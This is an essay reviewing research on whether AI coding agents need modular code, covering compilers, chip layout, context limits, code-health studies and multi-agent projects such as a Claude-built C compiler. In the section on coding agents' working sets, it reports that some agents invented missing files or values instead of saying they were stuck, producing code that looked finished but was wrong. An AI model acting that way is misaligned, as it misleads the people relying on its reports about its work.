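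Many compilers work on one file at a time, so they can't merge functions from different files. Whole-program optimisation removes this limit by delaying some of the work until all the files are together. It needs more time and memory, and a change to one file may force the tools to redo their work on others. This brings back the coupling between files that the programmer avoided, but the tools handle it automatically.

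Even so, compilers leave many boundaries in place. Copying a long function into a hundred places makes a program bigger and sometimes slower, so compilers mostly copy functions that are short or called very often. They also can't safely merge a program with code that somebody else will replace. If a compiler copied an encryption routine from a shared library into every program on a computer, a later security fix to the library would not reach those programs. The compiler can easily process the code on both sides of a boundary like this, so the boundary exists because of changing requirements and divided labour.

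Merged programs are also easier to understand than evolved circuits. Even when the machine code has lost its modules, the compiler can record which line of source code each instruction came from. Thompson's chip never had a modular version, so anyone who wants to understand it has to start from the finished circuit.

Chip designers have similar tools. They describe a processor as a hierarchy of modules, and a program translates the description into logic gates. They can tell the program to flatten the hierarchy, which means removing the module boundaries before it simplifies and places the gates. If one module inverts a signal and the next inverts it back, the program has to keep both inverters when it works on each module separately, but it can remove them after flattening. It can also shorten the wires by placing connected gates near each other, even if they came from different modules.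 The benefit depends on how much waste the boundaries caused, and a design whose modules exchange few signals gains little.

Engineers nevertheless lay out very large chips in blocks, because the tools run short of time and memory on designs with billions of transistors. If layout time grows with the 1.5th power of a design's size, each of a hundred equal blocks takes a thousandth as long as the whole chip would. Laying out all hundred takes a tenth as long on one computer, or a thousandth as long on a hundred computers working at once. But the layout wastes some space at block edges and misses savings that would come from optimising across blocks.

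Blocks have other advantages unrelated to the tool's capacity. Different teams can finish them separately, and a late correction to one doesn't disturb wires all over the chip. A company can buy a finished block from a supplier. If a chip has 64 identical processor cores, engineers can perfect one and copy it for the rest.

The tools' limited capacity is the most interesting of these reasons because it extends the bounded-cognition explanation to machines. A layout program can handle far more gates than a person can keep in mind, but engineers still have to divide the work for it. Sandberg expected any mind, however large, to need its work divided.

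### Programs for whole families of experiments

Automated search can also produce designs that people can read. The physicist Mario Krenn's research group uses computers to design quantum experiments, which are arrangements of equipment that put particles of light into a chosen state. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), the computer searches for a short Python program that can print the blueprint for every experiment in a family, instead of searching for the blueprint of a single experiment.

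One such family is the GHZ states, in which measurements of several particles all give one result or all give the other. There is a GHZ state for three particles, another for four, and so on. A search for a single blueprint could succeed for four particles without showing the physicist what to do for five, whereas a correct program has to contain the rule that connects the cases.

The team trained a transformer to write these programs. Running a program to get the states it produces is easy, but finding a program that produces given states is hard. The team therefore generated 56 million training samples by running programs, which took about 50,000 hours of processor time, and trained the model to work backwards from states to programs. They then sampled programs from it for families of states they wanted to create.

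Requiring a program to work for every size probably helps make it legible as much as the choice of Python does. Python code can still be a mess, but a short program that works for every size can't include a separate trick for each one. In this respect the task is like training a network on several goals that share parts. The resulting program needn't have modules, since a five-line rule may not need dividing, but it can still be legible because its pattern repeats.

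The model didn't arrive at readable designs on its own, since Krenn's group chose the family of states and the programming language. The method works only if the problem has a general rule to find. A radio chip for one frequency band may have no simple rule behind it, or may lose performance if the designer insists on one. For problems that come in families, though, asking a machine for a program that generates the designs, instead of for each design separately, is a practical way to keep its designs legible.

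### How closely these optimisers resemble an AI engineer

Thompson's genetic algorithm had a single, unchanging task and a score that it could measure in five seconds. The radio programs also have a fixed specification and a reliable simulator. Given Kashtan and Alon's results, we would expect tangled designs under these conditions, whatever the designer's memory. An engineer's task is usually less well defined. Customers change their minds, and nobody can calculate a score for a request such as "make the controls less confusing".

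The optimisers also don't maintain what they make. If the specification changes, their users can run the search again and discard the old design. Before a chip is manufactured, a few days of computing may cost less than keeping its layout easy to modify, but a new design doesn't help the owner of a phone that already contains the old chip. Software is easier to replace, so an AI engineer that could quickly rewrite and retest everything might behave more like these optimisers than a human engineer does.

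Language models that design chips are a closer comparison. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI's models improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's own AI chip, and in existing processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard. The models worked on existing blocks, so the finished chip has those boundaries whether or not the models needed them. OpenAI also had a model design a RISC-V core from a specification, which is a better test because the model can choose its own divisions. Its choices would still partly reflect the human designs it learned from.

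Claude's repairs to the radio layouts raise the same difficulty. The model grouped tiles by function before deciding which to change, as a human engineer might, but its instructions called for reasoning about circuits and included a table of standard shapes. Without that table, its average error in reading the evolved designs rose from 0.30 to 0.47, so it used knowledge about separate parts, at least when people supplied it. To test whether it needs to think in parts, researchers could give it the same failing layouts and five simulations but ask only for better tiles, with no diagnosis or circuit.

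## Experiments on AI coding agents given clean and tangled code

Language models can take in far more text at once than a person can. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put the context window of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the most text it can read at once, at 1.05 million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*. Glazkov guessed that the larger this window is, the better a model can do without layers of abstraction. But *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) argues that window size is a poor measure of working memory, because a short problem with many interacting constraints can overload a model long before its window is full.

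### How many facts a model can relate

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep score. For example, Leo starts with 15 points, Carol gives Leo 2, and Leo then loses 2 and later 3. The model must give Leo's final score, 12, in at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room to work through the steps. The model can see the list of changes throughout.

The 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got 85 per cent of single sums right, 44 per cent with three changes to follow, and 0.8 per cent with a hundred. Some models lost marks for ignoring the format, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the limit on every sequence of ten or more changes. But on the longest sequences, 326 of the 360 answers were a single wrong number, so format doesn't explain most of those failures.

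When the models could write out their steps, accuracy on lists of three to seven changes rose from 32 to 88 per cent, and all eight models that the researchers used through commercial services got every item right. A coding agent can write notes and run programs, so its limit without these aids matters less than the lower scores suggest.

Even plain recall has a limit. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of names, each with a task, then asked for the task that belonged to one name. Across 29 open models, recall fell halfway to chance at between 3 and 24 pairs, and 24 was the most the test could measure. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so we can infer little about today's best systems from these results.

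Stronger models also find relations harder than separate facts. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 word lists about 128,000 tokens long and asked them to find a particular run of consecutive words. The models did better when each word had to contain certain letters than when neighbouring words had to be in alphabetical order, although the lists were equally long. (An agent could solve either puzzle with a few lines of Python.)

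*RepoReasoner* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with code. Models received exactly the files a program had used, 10,000 tokens in all, and had to predict its output. A coding model with 14 billion parameters scored 51.9 per cent, and even the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hit a ceiling. These models are now old, but they can't have failed because they were looking at the wrong files.

### What a coding agent keeps in view

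Coding agents can succeed using only a small part of their context windows. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that successful agents typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that success rates were lower with longer contexts. This could be because hard bugs take longer to fix. But they also tested models on 64,000-token inputs that were guaranteed to contain the relevant files, and concluded that models can use much less context than they can accept. They credited the agents' success to dividing the work into short steps.

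Belcak and colleagues deliberately kept the context short by repeatedly compacting the history of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy with contexts of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. On software tasks, performance didn't collapse even when the agent took only one action before each compaction. For three open models, serving a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as serving a 16,000-token one.

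The software tasks include real bug reports from popular projects that people wrote and organised. An agent may manage with 16,000 tokens because somebody had already arranged the code so that most changes depend on only a few files. Its success with a short context therefore doesn't show that agents can do without modules. Repeating the experiment on tangled programs would test whether short contexts still suffice.

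Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, offer a way to describe what an agent needs. For a single edit, let C be the set of facts that the edit depends on, R the facts in the agent's context, and K the facts that the model knows from training. The number of missing facts is

D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|.

If an edit depends on five facts, and the agent has three from its context and a fourth from training, D is 1. A larger context can increase R, and modularity reduces C. With information hiding, for example, an agent that changes how Parnas's indexing program packs characters needs facts about one module instead of five.

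Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by inventing four software libraries and asking models to update programs from the old version of each library to the new one. Each update had 12 requirements. Without the rules and the source files, the models met none in any of 154 trials. With them, the models met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials, and all 12 in 213. It didn't matter whether a fact was next to the edit or at the far end of a context of 128,000 characters.

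When a fact was missing, agents usually guessed. Some models always reported that they were stuck, but others never did and invented the missing file or value instead. So if a file assumes two-digit years and an agent hasn't seen it, the agent may write code that looks finished but is wrong.

Current models also break things by overlooking a dependency. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol that added an error check to code that every input passed through. The check rejected any string followed by a line break, including the one in every line that imported another file. In one group of runs, agents caused 15 failures of this kind. In 14 of them, the agent had tested its edit, but never with an input that the edit now rejected.

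### CodeHealth and broken programs

CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 for how easy a file of code is for people to understand. It falls as a program called CodeScene finds more or worse "code smells", such as deeply nested instructions, duplicated passages, or a function with too many parameters. A file that scores 9 or more counts as healthy. In an earlier study, the score matched human judgements of maintainability better than rival measures or the average human expert did.

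Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether the score also predicts how well AI can edit code. (Borg and Tornhill work for the company that makes CodeScene.) The team asked models to refactor Python programs, which means improving their design without changing what they do. The programs were contest solutions of 60 to 120 lines and came with tests. The team counted a refactored program as broken if it failed any of its tests.

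Five medium-sized models each refactored 5,000 programs, half of which were healthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent running the same model, refactored only 1,000 because of the expense.

| Model or agent | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken | Healthy rate divided by unhealthy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 54% | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 59% | 0.75 |
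| GLM-4 | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19% | 28% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 0.83 |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% | 0.73 |

All five medium-sized models broke significantly fewer healthy programs than unhealthy ones. The difference was not significant for Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Code. This may be because stronger models have less need for structure made for people, or because Claude Code was cautious.

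Claude Code made cautious changes. Among the programs it didn't break, it left the CodeHealth score unchanged in about 69 per cent of the healthy ones and 61 per cent of the unhealthy ones, mostly because it only renamed variables and tidied the layout. The same model without the agent made much bolder changes, raising the score in 58 per cent of the healthy programs that still worked and 82 per cent of the unhealthy ones, but it broke about three times as many programs as Claude Code did. Claude Code's low break rate therefore reflects how little it changed, and isn't evidence of how well it handles tangled code.

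Caution alone can't explain the result for Sonnet 4.5, but the sample size might. Healthy code reduced the model's break rate by 17 per cent (last column of the table), about as much as for GLM-4 or Granite. At the same two break rates, a sample of 5,000 would have made the difference statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that healthy code reduces breakages proportionally less for stronger models. But stronger models broke fewer programs with either kind of code, so the same proportional reduction prevents fewer breakages.

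Even for the weaker models, the score was a poor predictor of whether refactoring a particular program would fail. Simple decision trees that combined it with two other measures did only slightly better than chance. The programs were also less varied than a company's code would be, and too few scored below 7 to show what happens in really bad code. Each file stood alone, so the experiment tested the structure within files but not the coupling between them.

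Borg and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how well the medium-sized models could predict each next token in healthy and unhealthy code. Greater familiarity from training, measured this way, doesn't seem to be why models find healthy code easier.

### The cost of reading

An agent may succeed with tangled code but use more tokens on it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studied 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents had written, drawn from 246 software projects. For each one, four AI reviewers looked for problems and a fifth agent made the corrections. The researchers repeated this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had registered their hypothesis and analysis before the corrections began.

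Each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens, depending on the model, for pull requests of the same size. The typical unhealthy request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7, a difference that corresponds to 22 to 35 per cent fewer tokens for the healthy one. The agents used most of the extra tokens while reviewing. They took more turns to review unhealthy code but wrote about as many comments on it as on healthy code.

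However, the unhealthy files were also much longer, with a median of 2,146 lines compared with 128 for the healthy files. The agents' reading tool returned at most 500 lines at a time, so an agent would need five calls to read the median unhealthy file and one to read the median healthy file. When the researchers added file size to the analysis, the saving per point shrank to 0.9 per cent for DeepSeek and 2.3 per cent for Qwen, and became a 1.8 per cent increase for Sonnet 5. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

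Gullstrand Heander and colleagues think poor structure raises the cost of review by making files longer, because a file usually grows long when nobody has divided it into sensible parts. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that some files are long for other reasons, such as holding a big table of data. The study is good evidence that using agents to review long files costs more, but much weaker evidence that tangled code costs more to review than clear code of the same length.

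The study also doesn't show that the agents' working memory was overloaded. Most reviews used only a fraction of the context limit, and the researchers declined to call the extra effort cognitive load. Even a designer with a perfect memory has to read a file once, so AI agents have a reason to want small files regardless of how many facts they can relate to one another. None of the three models was its developer's most capable, so the best models may behave differently.

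Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the same question in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. They work for SonarSource and used its code analyser to measure cleanliness. They had AI agents make a second version of each of six programs, either by messing up clean code or by cleaning messy code. The two versions did the same things and had the same overall architecture. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

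The agent passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1 per cent on the messier ones, so cleanliness made little difference to success. On the cleaner code it read 7 per cent fewer tokens and wrote 8.5 per cent fewer. It also returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt take this as a sign that it was less uncertain about its edits.

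Nearly all of the saving came from tasks that involved more than one module. On those tasks, the agent read 10.7 per cent fewer tokens and returned to edited files half as often. On tasks inside a single complicated function or class, it read 1.8 per cent more tokens. The cleaning had split many of these functions and classes into smaller functions, so the agent had less code to work through in each place but more places to look.

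Splitting code into smaller functions helped the agent in one task but not in another. In the first, the original program used two functions, each several hundred lines long, to handle every kind of instruction. The cleaner version replaced each of them with a short function that called about ten others, all with descriptive names. The agent could search for the name it needed, and it read 35 per cent fewer tokens. In the second, the cleaner version added small functions around a complicated core but left the core unchanged, and the agent read 8 per cent more tokens. These results suggest that a module helps an agent mainly when its name and boundary show where to look.

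Results for individual tasks varied widely around these averages. Agents used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in only 16 of the 27 tasks where the two versions were meant to differ, and the effect ranged from 47 per cent fewer tokens to 44 per cent more.

A saving of 7 per cent may still be enough to make cleaning worthwhile. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of around four million tokens per task on a standard benchmark, so a 7 per cent saving would be about 280,000 tokens per task. If cleaning part of a program took two million tokens, it would save more than that over eight such tasks. An agent that expected to change the code only once or twice would use fewer tokens by leaving it messy.

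### Changing only the modularity

Cleanliness and CodeHealth combine several properties, including naming, nesting and duplication. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, tried to isolate modularity. Another team had reported that models write better programs after seeing modular examples, but that team had used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the examples, and the rewriting could have improved them in other ways.

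Kang and colleagues scored modularity by counting the independent paths through a program. They assumed that an ideal function has five, so a program with 20 paths should have four functions and would score 0.5 if it had only two. They had GPT-3.5 divide undivided programs into functions, as the other team had done. Human programmers then put the contents of each function back where the program had called it and changed nothing else, which produced pairs of examples that differed only in modularity.

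The models saw two examples and then wrote solutions to new contest problems. On one set of problems, the undivided examples worked slightly better for four of the five models. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, solved 14.4 per cent of the problems at the first attempt with undivided examples and 14.3 per cent with modular ones. On another set, modular examples worked slightly better for both models tested. Rewriting the examples with GPT-3.5 often helped, whether or not they kept their functions, so the earlier team had probably mistaken a benefit of rewriting for a benefit of modularity.

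This is the cleanest comparison of modularity alone, but it is narrow. The models were much weaker than current ones, and they only had to learn from the examples, not change them. Modules are unlikely to help even a person with a short contest program that nobody will ever revise. They could still matter a great deal in a program of a million lines.

Trivedi and Schmitt used real programs and real changes, but both versions in each pair had the same architecture, so the largest module boundaries mostly stayed where they were. A more direct test would scale up Parnas's two designs to thousands of files and have an agent make the same changes to both, including some that neither was designed for. If a stronger agent did equally well on both designs, at the same cost, that would be good evidence that it no longer needed modules.

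Mohammadi and colleagues varied the coupling of the task instead. One task required edits across a program that had to agree with one another, and the other required separate repairs to 12 unrelated files. Splitting the work among several agents hurt performance on the coupled task but not on the independent repairs. The runs were small and exploratory, so only the direction of the result means much.

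*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* gives an example of how dividing work among agents can go wrong. A main agent wrote the core of a programming language and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed to call back into the part of the core that tracks which functions are running, but no agent had provided a way to do this. An agent working alone passed the tests that depended on this connection. Giving each subagent more memory would not have supplied the missing interface, because none of them had the job of designing it.

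## Observations of the software AI agents build

In these experiments, people chose or prepared the code and the tasks. To learn what agents produce in ordinary use, researchers have mostly used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects.

### Projects that adopt agents

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file. Adopters wrote much more code for two months, after which the gain disappeared. Their code also became more complex, and that increase lasted.

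Complexity here is a score for the whole project. It rises with every branch and loop, and faster when they are nested, so a project's score goes up as it grows. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues still found about 9 per cent more complexity in projects that used Cursor.

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied about 400 projects whose first visible AI tool was an autonomous agent. They grouped the projects by whether each stored written instructions for AI tools alongside the code. The table shows the average change after adoption, relative to similar projects without the tool.

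| Measure | Cursor adopters (He and colleagues) | Agents, no stored instructions (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | Agents, stored instructions (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total complexity | +42% | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +15% | +14% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +48% | +69% |

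Projects with instructions added more code than those without, but their complexity grew less. The instructions may have helped, but these projects were also better known, with a median of 174 stars (users' bookmarks) against 55, and their developers may have been more careful or used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard the difference as a hypothesis for others to test.

These scores mainly measure what happens inside functions, and a project can have complicated functions but clean boundaries between its modules. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) measured the boundaries by counting structural faults, such as packages (groups of related code) that depend on one another in a circle. The study followed 74 Java projects for six months before and after the developers adopted agents, along with 77 similar projects.

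Adopters' code grew by 12.8 per cent relative to the other projects and their packages by 9.7 per cent, but the number of faults hardly changed (up 1.1 per cent). Measures of coupling didn't change significantly either. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but haven't tested, that agents write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them.

That would loosely fit the prediction that a designer with a larger memory keeps modules but makes them bigger and harder to read. By these figures, though, the average package grew by only about 3 per cent, and people had already drawn most of the boundaries in these mature projects. The estimated change in faults is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 8 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent. The upper end is nearly as large as the growth in code.

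### Writing the same thing twice

An agent that writes a second version of an existing function breaks Parnas's rule, because anyone who later changes the design decision behind the function has to find both versions.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for new functions that repeated existing ones in 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI. They used a model to score how similar in meaning each new function was to every existing one. They kept the highest score for each pull request, and these scores averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Reviewers don't seem to have minded, since in a larger sample of projects their comments tended to be more neutral or positive on agents' work than on people's.

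*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), by contrast, reports more duplicated lines in human-written files than in AI-generated ones, mostly because the same lines appeared in several files. The sampling may explain part of the gap, since the researchers took up to two human files for each AI file, which gave the human files more chances to match.

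Both results could be right, because the two teams counted different things. People copy and paste code, and a tool that compares lines finds the copies. Huang and colleagues believe that agents tend to write the same logic again in different words, which such a tool misses. This kind of repetition is also worse for a human reader, who can't find the second version by searching for the text of the first.

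Agents tidy code, but rarely to remove repetition. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 sets of changes that agents had made to Java programs, 89 per cent of them by OpenAI's Codex. The agent had explicitly set out to refactor in 26 per cent of the sets. Among refactorings with an identifiable motive, the main motive was removing duplication in 1.1 per cent and making code reusable in 4.6 per cent. Earlier research at Microsoft found figures of 13.7 and 12.9 per cent for human developers, but it used different methods, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

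The typical refactoring left the number of design faults unchanged. But when agents moved part of a class (a unit that combines data with the functions that use it) into a new subclass, they shortened the original class by a median of 87.5 lines. So agents can create smaller modules, but either they seldom do so unprompted or developers seldom ask them to.

Programmers and agents also remove agents' code more often, and sooner, than people's code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Of the functions and classes that agents had added, 7.3 per cent were later removed, after a median of three days, compared with 4.1 per cent of those that people had added, after a median of 34 days. If developers can now easily discard and rewrite code, they have less reason to make it easy to change. But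 fast removal could equally mean that the code was wrong.

### Agents that extend their own programs

Most GitHub projects mix people's decisions with agents' decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves the structure entirely to the agent. Its 36 programming problems, with 196 steps in all, specify only what the program should do. At each step, the agent sees its existing code and the new requirements, but not its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to two more languages, to searches by grammatical structure, to automatic corrections and finally to another three languages. If the agent builds assumptions about Python into the core of the program, the later steps become harder.

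Orlanski and colleagues measured how far complexity had piled up in a few large functions, which they call erosion. The weight of a function is

number of independent paths × √(number of lines),

and erosion is the share of the program's total weight that lies in functions with more than ten paths. A function with 16 paths and 100 lines weighs 16 × 10 = 160. Eight functions with four paths and 25 lines each weigh 4 × 5 = 20, or 160 together. A program made of these nine functions has an erosion of 50 per cent. If the agent meets each new requirement by adding another branch to the big function, erosion rises.

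Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs. The agents' programs were on average twice as eroded as 473 human-written Python projects, which deteriorated less often and more slowly. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow its deterioration.

The comparison with people is rough, because the human projects were different programs, many of them probably much larger. The basic instructions were also only to solve the current problem, so the agents had little reason to prepare for the next step. Their situation was like that of the populations that Kashtan and Alon evolved under a fixed goal.

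If modules mainly compensate for weak designers, stronger models should write more tangled code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports that Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby found that stronger models do write more tangled code. *Microskill Architecture* (2026) describes generated code that looks tidy because its functions are in separate files, but the files have circular dependencies.

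The *SlopCodeBench* results show no consistent trend across model versions. Erosion fell from 73 per cent with GPT 5.2 Codex to 49 per cent with GPT 5.5, which solved the most steps. With Anthropic's models, it rose from 70 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 76 per cent with Opus 4.7, a small change given how much the programs varied. Capability therefore can't be the only influence on erosion, and how each company trains its models may matter more.

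Tangled code doesn't seem to hurt the agents much at first. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan and Zhang (2026) gave agents 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Building on their own earlier changes lowered the agents' success at later tasks by 5.6 percentage points on average. Pan and Zhang attribute the drop mainly to errors the agents had left behind, which made earlier tests fail, and less to code that was harder to maintain.

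*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also reports that complexity and wordiness don't fully explain why agents' code is harder to build on. The causes were often subtler differences in how the code behaved. But three changes are very few, and in the longer *SlopCodeBench* problems, the average cost of a step more than doubled between the first and the last, though the later steps also involved more code and requirements.

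### Sixteen agents and a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes an experiment from early 2026 in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three families of processor.

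No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder, and if two agents chose the same task, the second had to pick another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and then merged its changes with the other agents' changes. These often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves.

The agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Building Linux was a single enormous test, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. They achieved no more than one agent would have alone.

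Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for only a random selection. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. Like the clicks of the dials in Simon's safe, these tests let the agents work on separate parts of the problem. Some pairs of files failed together although each worked without the other, and finding these pairs took a separate search.

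The agents collided because none of them knew what the other fifteen were doing at that moment. A larger memory would not have prevented this, since all sixteen could already read the whole program. The remedy was possible because the programmers of Linux had long before divided it into files that a compiler can translate one at a time.

Limited memory caused a different problem. Each session began with no knowledge of the project, and the agent spent considerable time getting oriented, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes for later sessions. At roughly ten tokens a line, the finished compiler would be about a million tokens long, enough to fill the context window of GPT 5.6 Sol. Even a single agent would probably have had to work on one part at a time.

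Carlini also imposed some of the structure. He required the compiler to support several kinds of processor and to use a particular intermediate form between C and machine code, which lets separate parts of the compiler improve a program in turn. He told every agent to break the problem into small pieces. He assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist, and another to criticise the design and restructure it.

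Even so, new features frequently broke old ones towards the end, and Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, thought it resembled a "competent textbook implementation".

### Planners and workers

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes larger teams at Cursor, with hundreds of agents writing over a million lines of code for one project, by the company's own count. Cursor had first given such work to a single agent, but the task was too large for it, according to *Towards self-driving codebases*, Plushcap's summary of a later post. Agents working as equals also did badly. ZenML, which keeps a database of such projects, reports that they delayed one another with locks and avoided risky changes.

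Cursor then organized its agents into a hierarchy. As Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. Fortune (2026) compares the arrangement to a software team. In a later version, thousands of agents ran for a week and made most of the changes to an experimental web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that Cursor expected flaws in the code and never intended outsiders to use the browser. The project is therefore better evidence that agents can coordinate on this scale than that they produce well-structured programs.

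In these teams, the effects of bounded capacity and divided labour are hard to separate. Cursor divided the work partly because one agent couldn't handle it alone, and a more capable agent might need fewer helpers and boundaries. But companies will also use many agents to finish sooner, and those agents will still need agreed interfaces. If Conway's law applies to agents, the structure of the code should also reflect the hierarchy of planners. Researchers could check this by comparing the programs that differently organised teams write for the same specification.

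### Writing for AI readers

Programmers already write a lot of text for AI agents to read. The most familiar kind is the context file, a page or more of plain instructions that an agent loads at the start of each session. Ghimire and Damian cite a census that found instructions for agents in 26 per cent of 22,854 popular GitHub projects. In another study they cite, 68 per cent of 2,303 context files described the program's architecture. A typical file lists the main folders and may add rules about which parts of the program can use which others.

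Ghimire and Damian compared 184 of these rules with the code. The code already broke 33 of them (18 per cent) when they were written, and it continued to break nearly all of those 33. Some files evidently describe the program a team would like to have. A human newcomer who noticed the contradiction might ask a colleague, but an agent may follow the file or copy the code without asking.

Carlini also adapted the compiler's tests to the agents that read their output. The tests printed only a few lines, since long output would fill an agent's context, and agents had to record each error on one line with the word ERROR so that a text search would find it. These changes don't make the program harder for people to follow.

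The agents wrote the compiler in Rust and the *SlopCodeBench* programs in Python, both languages designed for people. A language designed for AI programmers would start at a disadvantage, because models learn from existing code and little code would exist in the new language. Its inventors could translate existing programs into it, but the translations would keep most of the divisions the original programmers made.

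### Modules that agents may have copied

Modular code is weak evidence that agents need modules. Textbooks usually divide a compiler into the same few stages, and Claude had presumably learned from many such books and from real compilers. It would probably have produced a textbook design even if modules did not help it.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that AI-generated code is simpler, more repetitive and more uniform than human code, and that it contains more unused parameters and class-like scaffolding. Unused structure can't help an agent manage complexity. It could be preparation for later changes, but it seems more likely that agents learned to write it from programs where it had a purpose.

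Agents may also use modules because people tell them to. Ghimire and Damian cite experiments in which the share of tests agents passed was 27 percentage points lower when the task prescribed more of the structure, such as particular layers. Structure that suits people may therefore hinder agents, although some of the drop could come from having more requirements to meet.

People then decide which code to keep. In Horikawa and colleagues' sample, projects accepted 87 per cent of the agents' pull requests. If reviewers tended to reject the ones they couldn't follow, the accepted code would be more legible than what agents write when nobody is checking. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers accept a lot of repetition, so their reviewing may not be very strict.

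Tangled code could also be imitation, since people have written plenty of it, and an agent that writes it may still work better with modules. Module boundaries where human programmers wouldn't put them would be stronger evidence that agents need modules, because an agent could hardly have copied them. The evidence would be stronger still if those boundaries made the agent's later changes easier.
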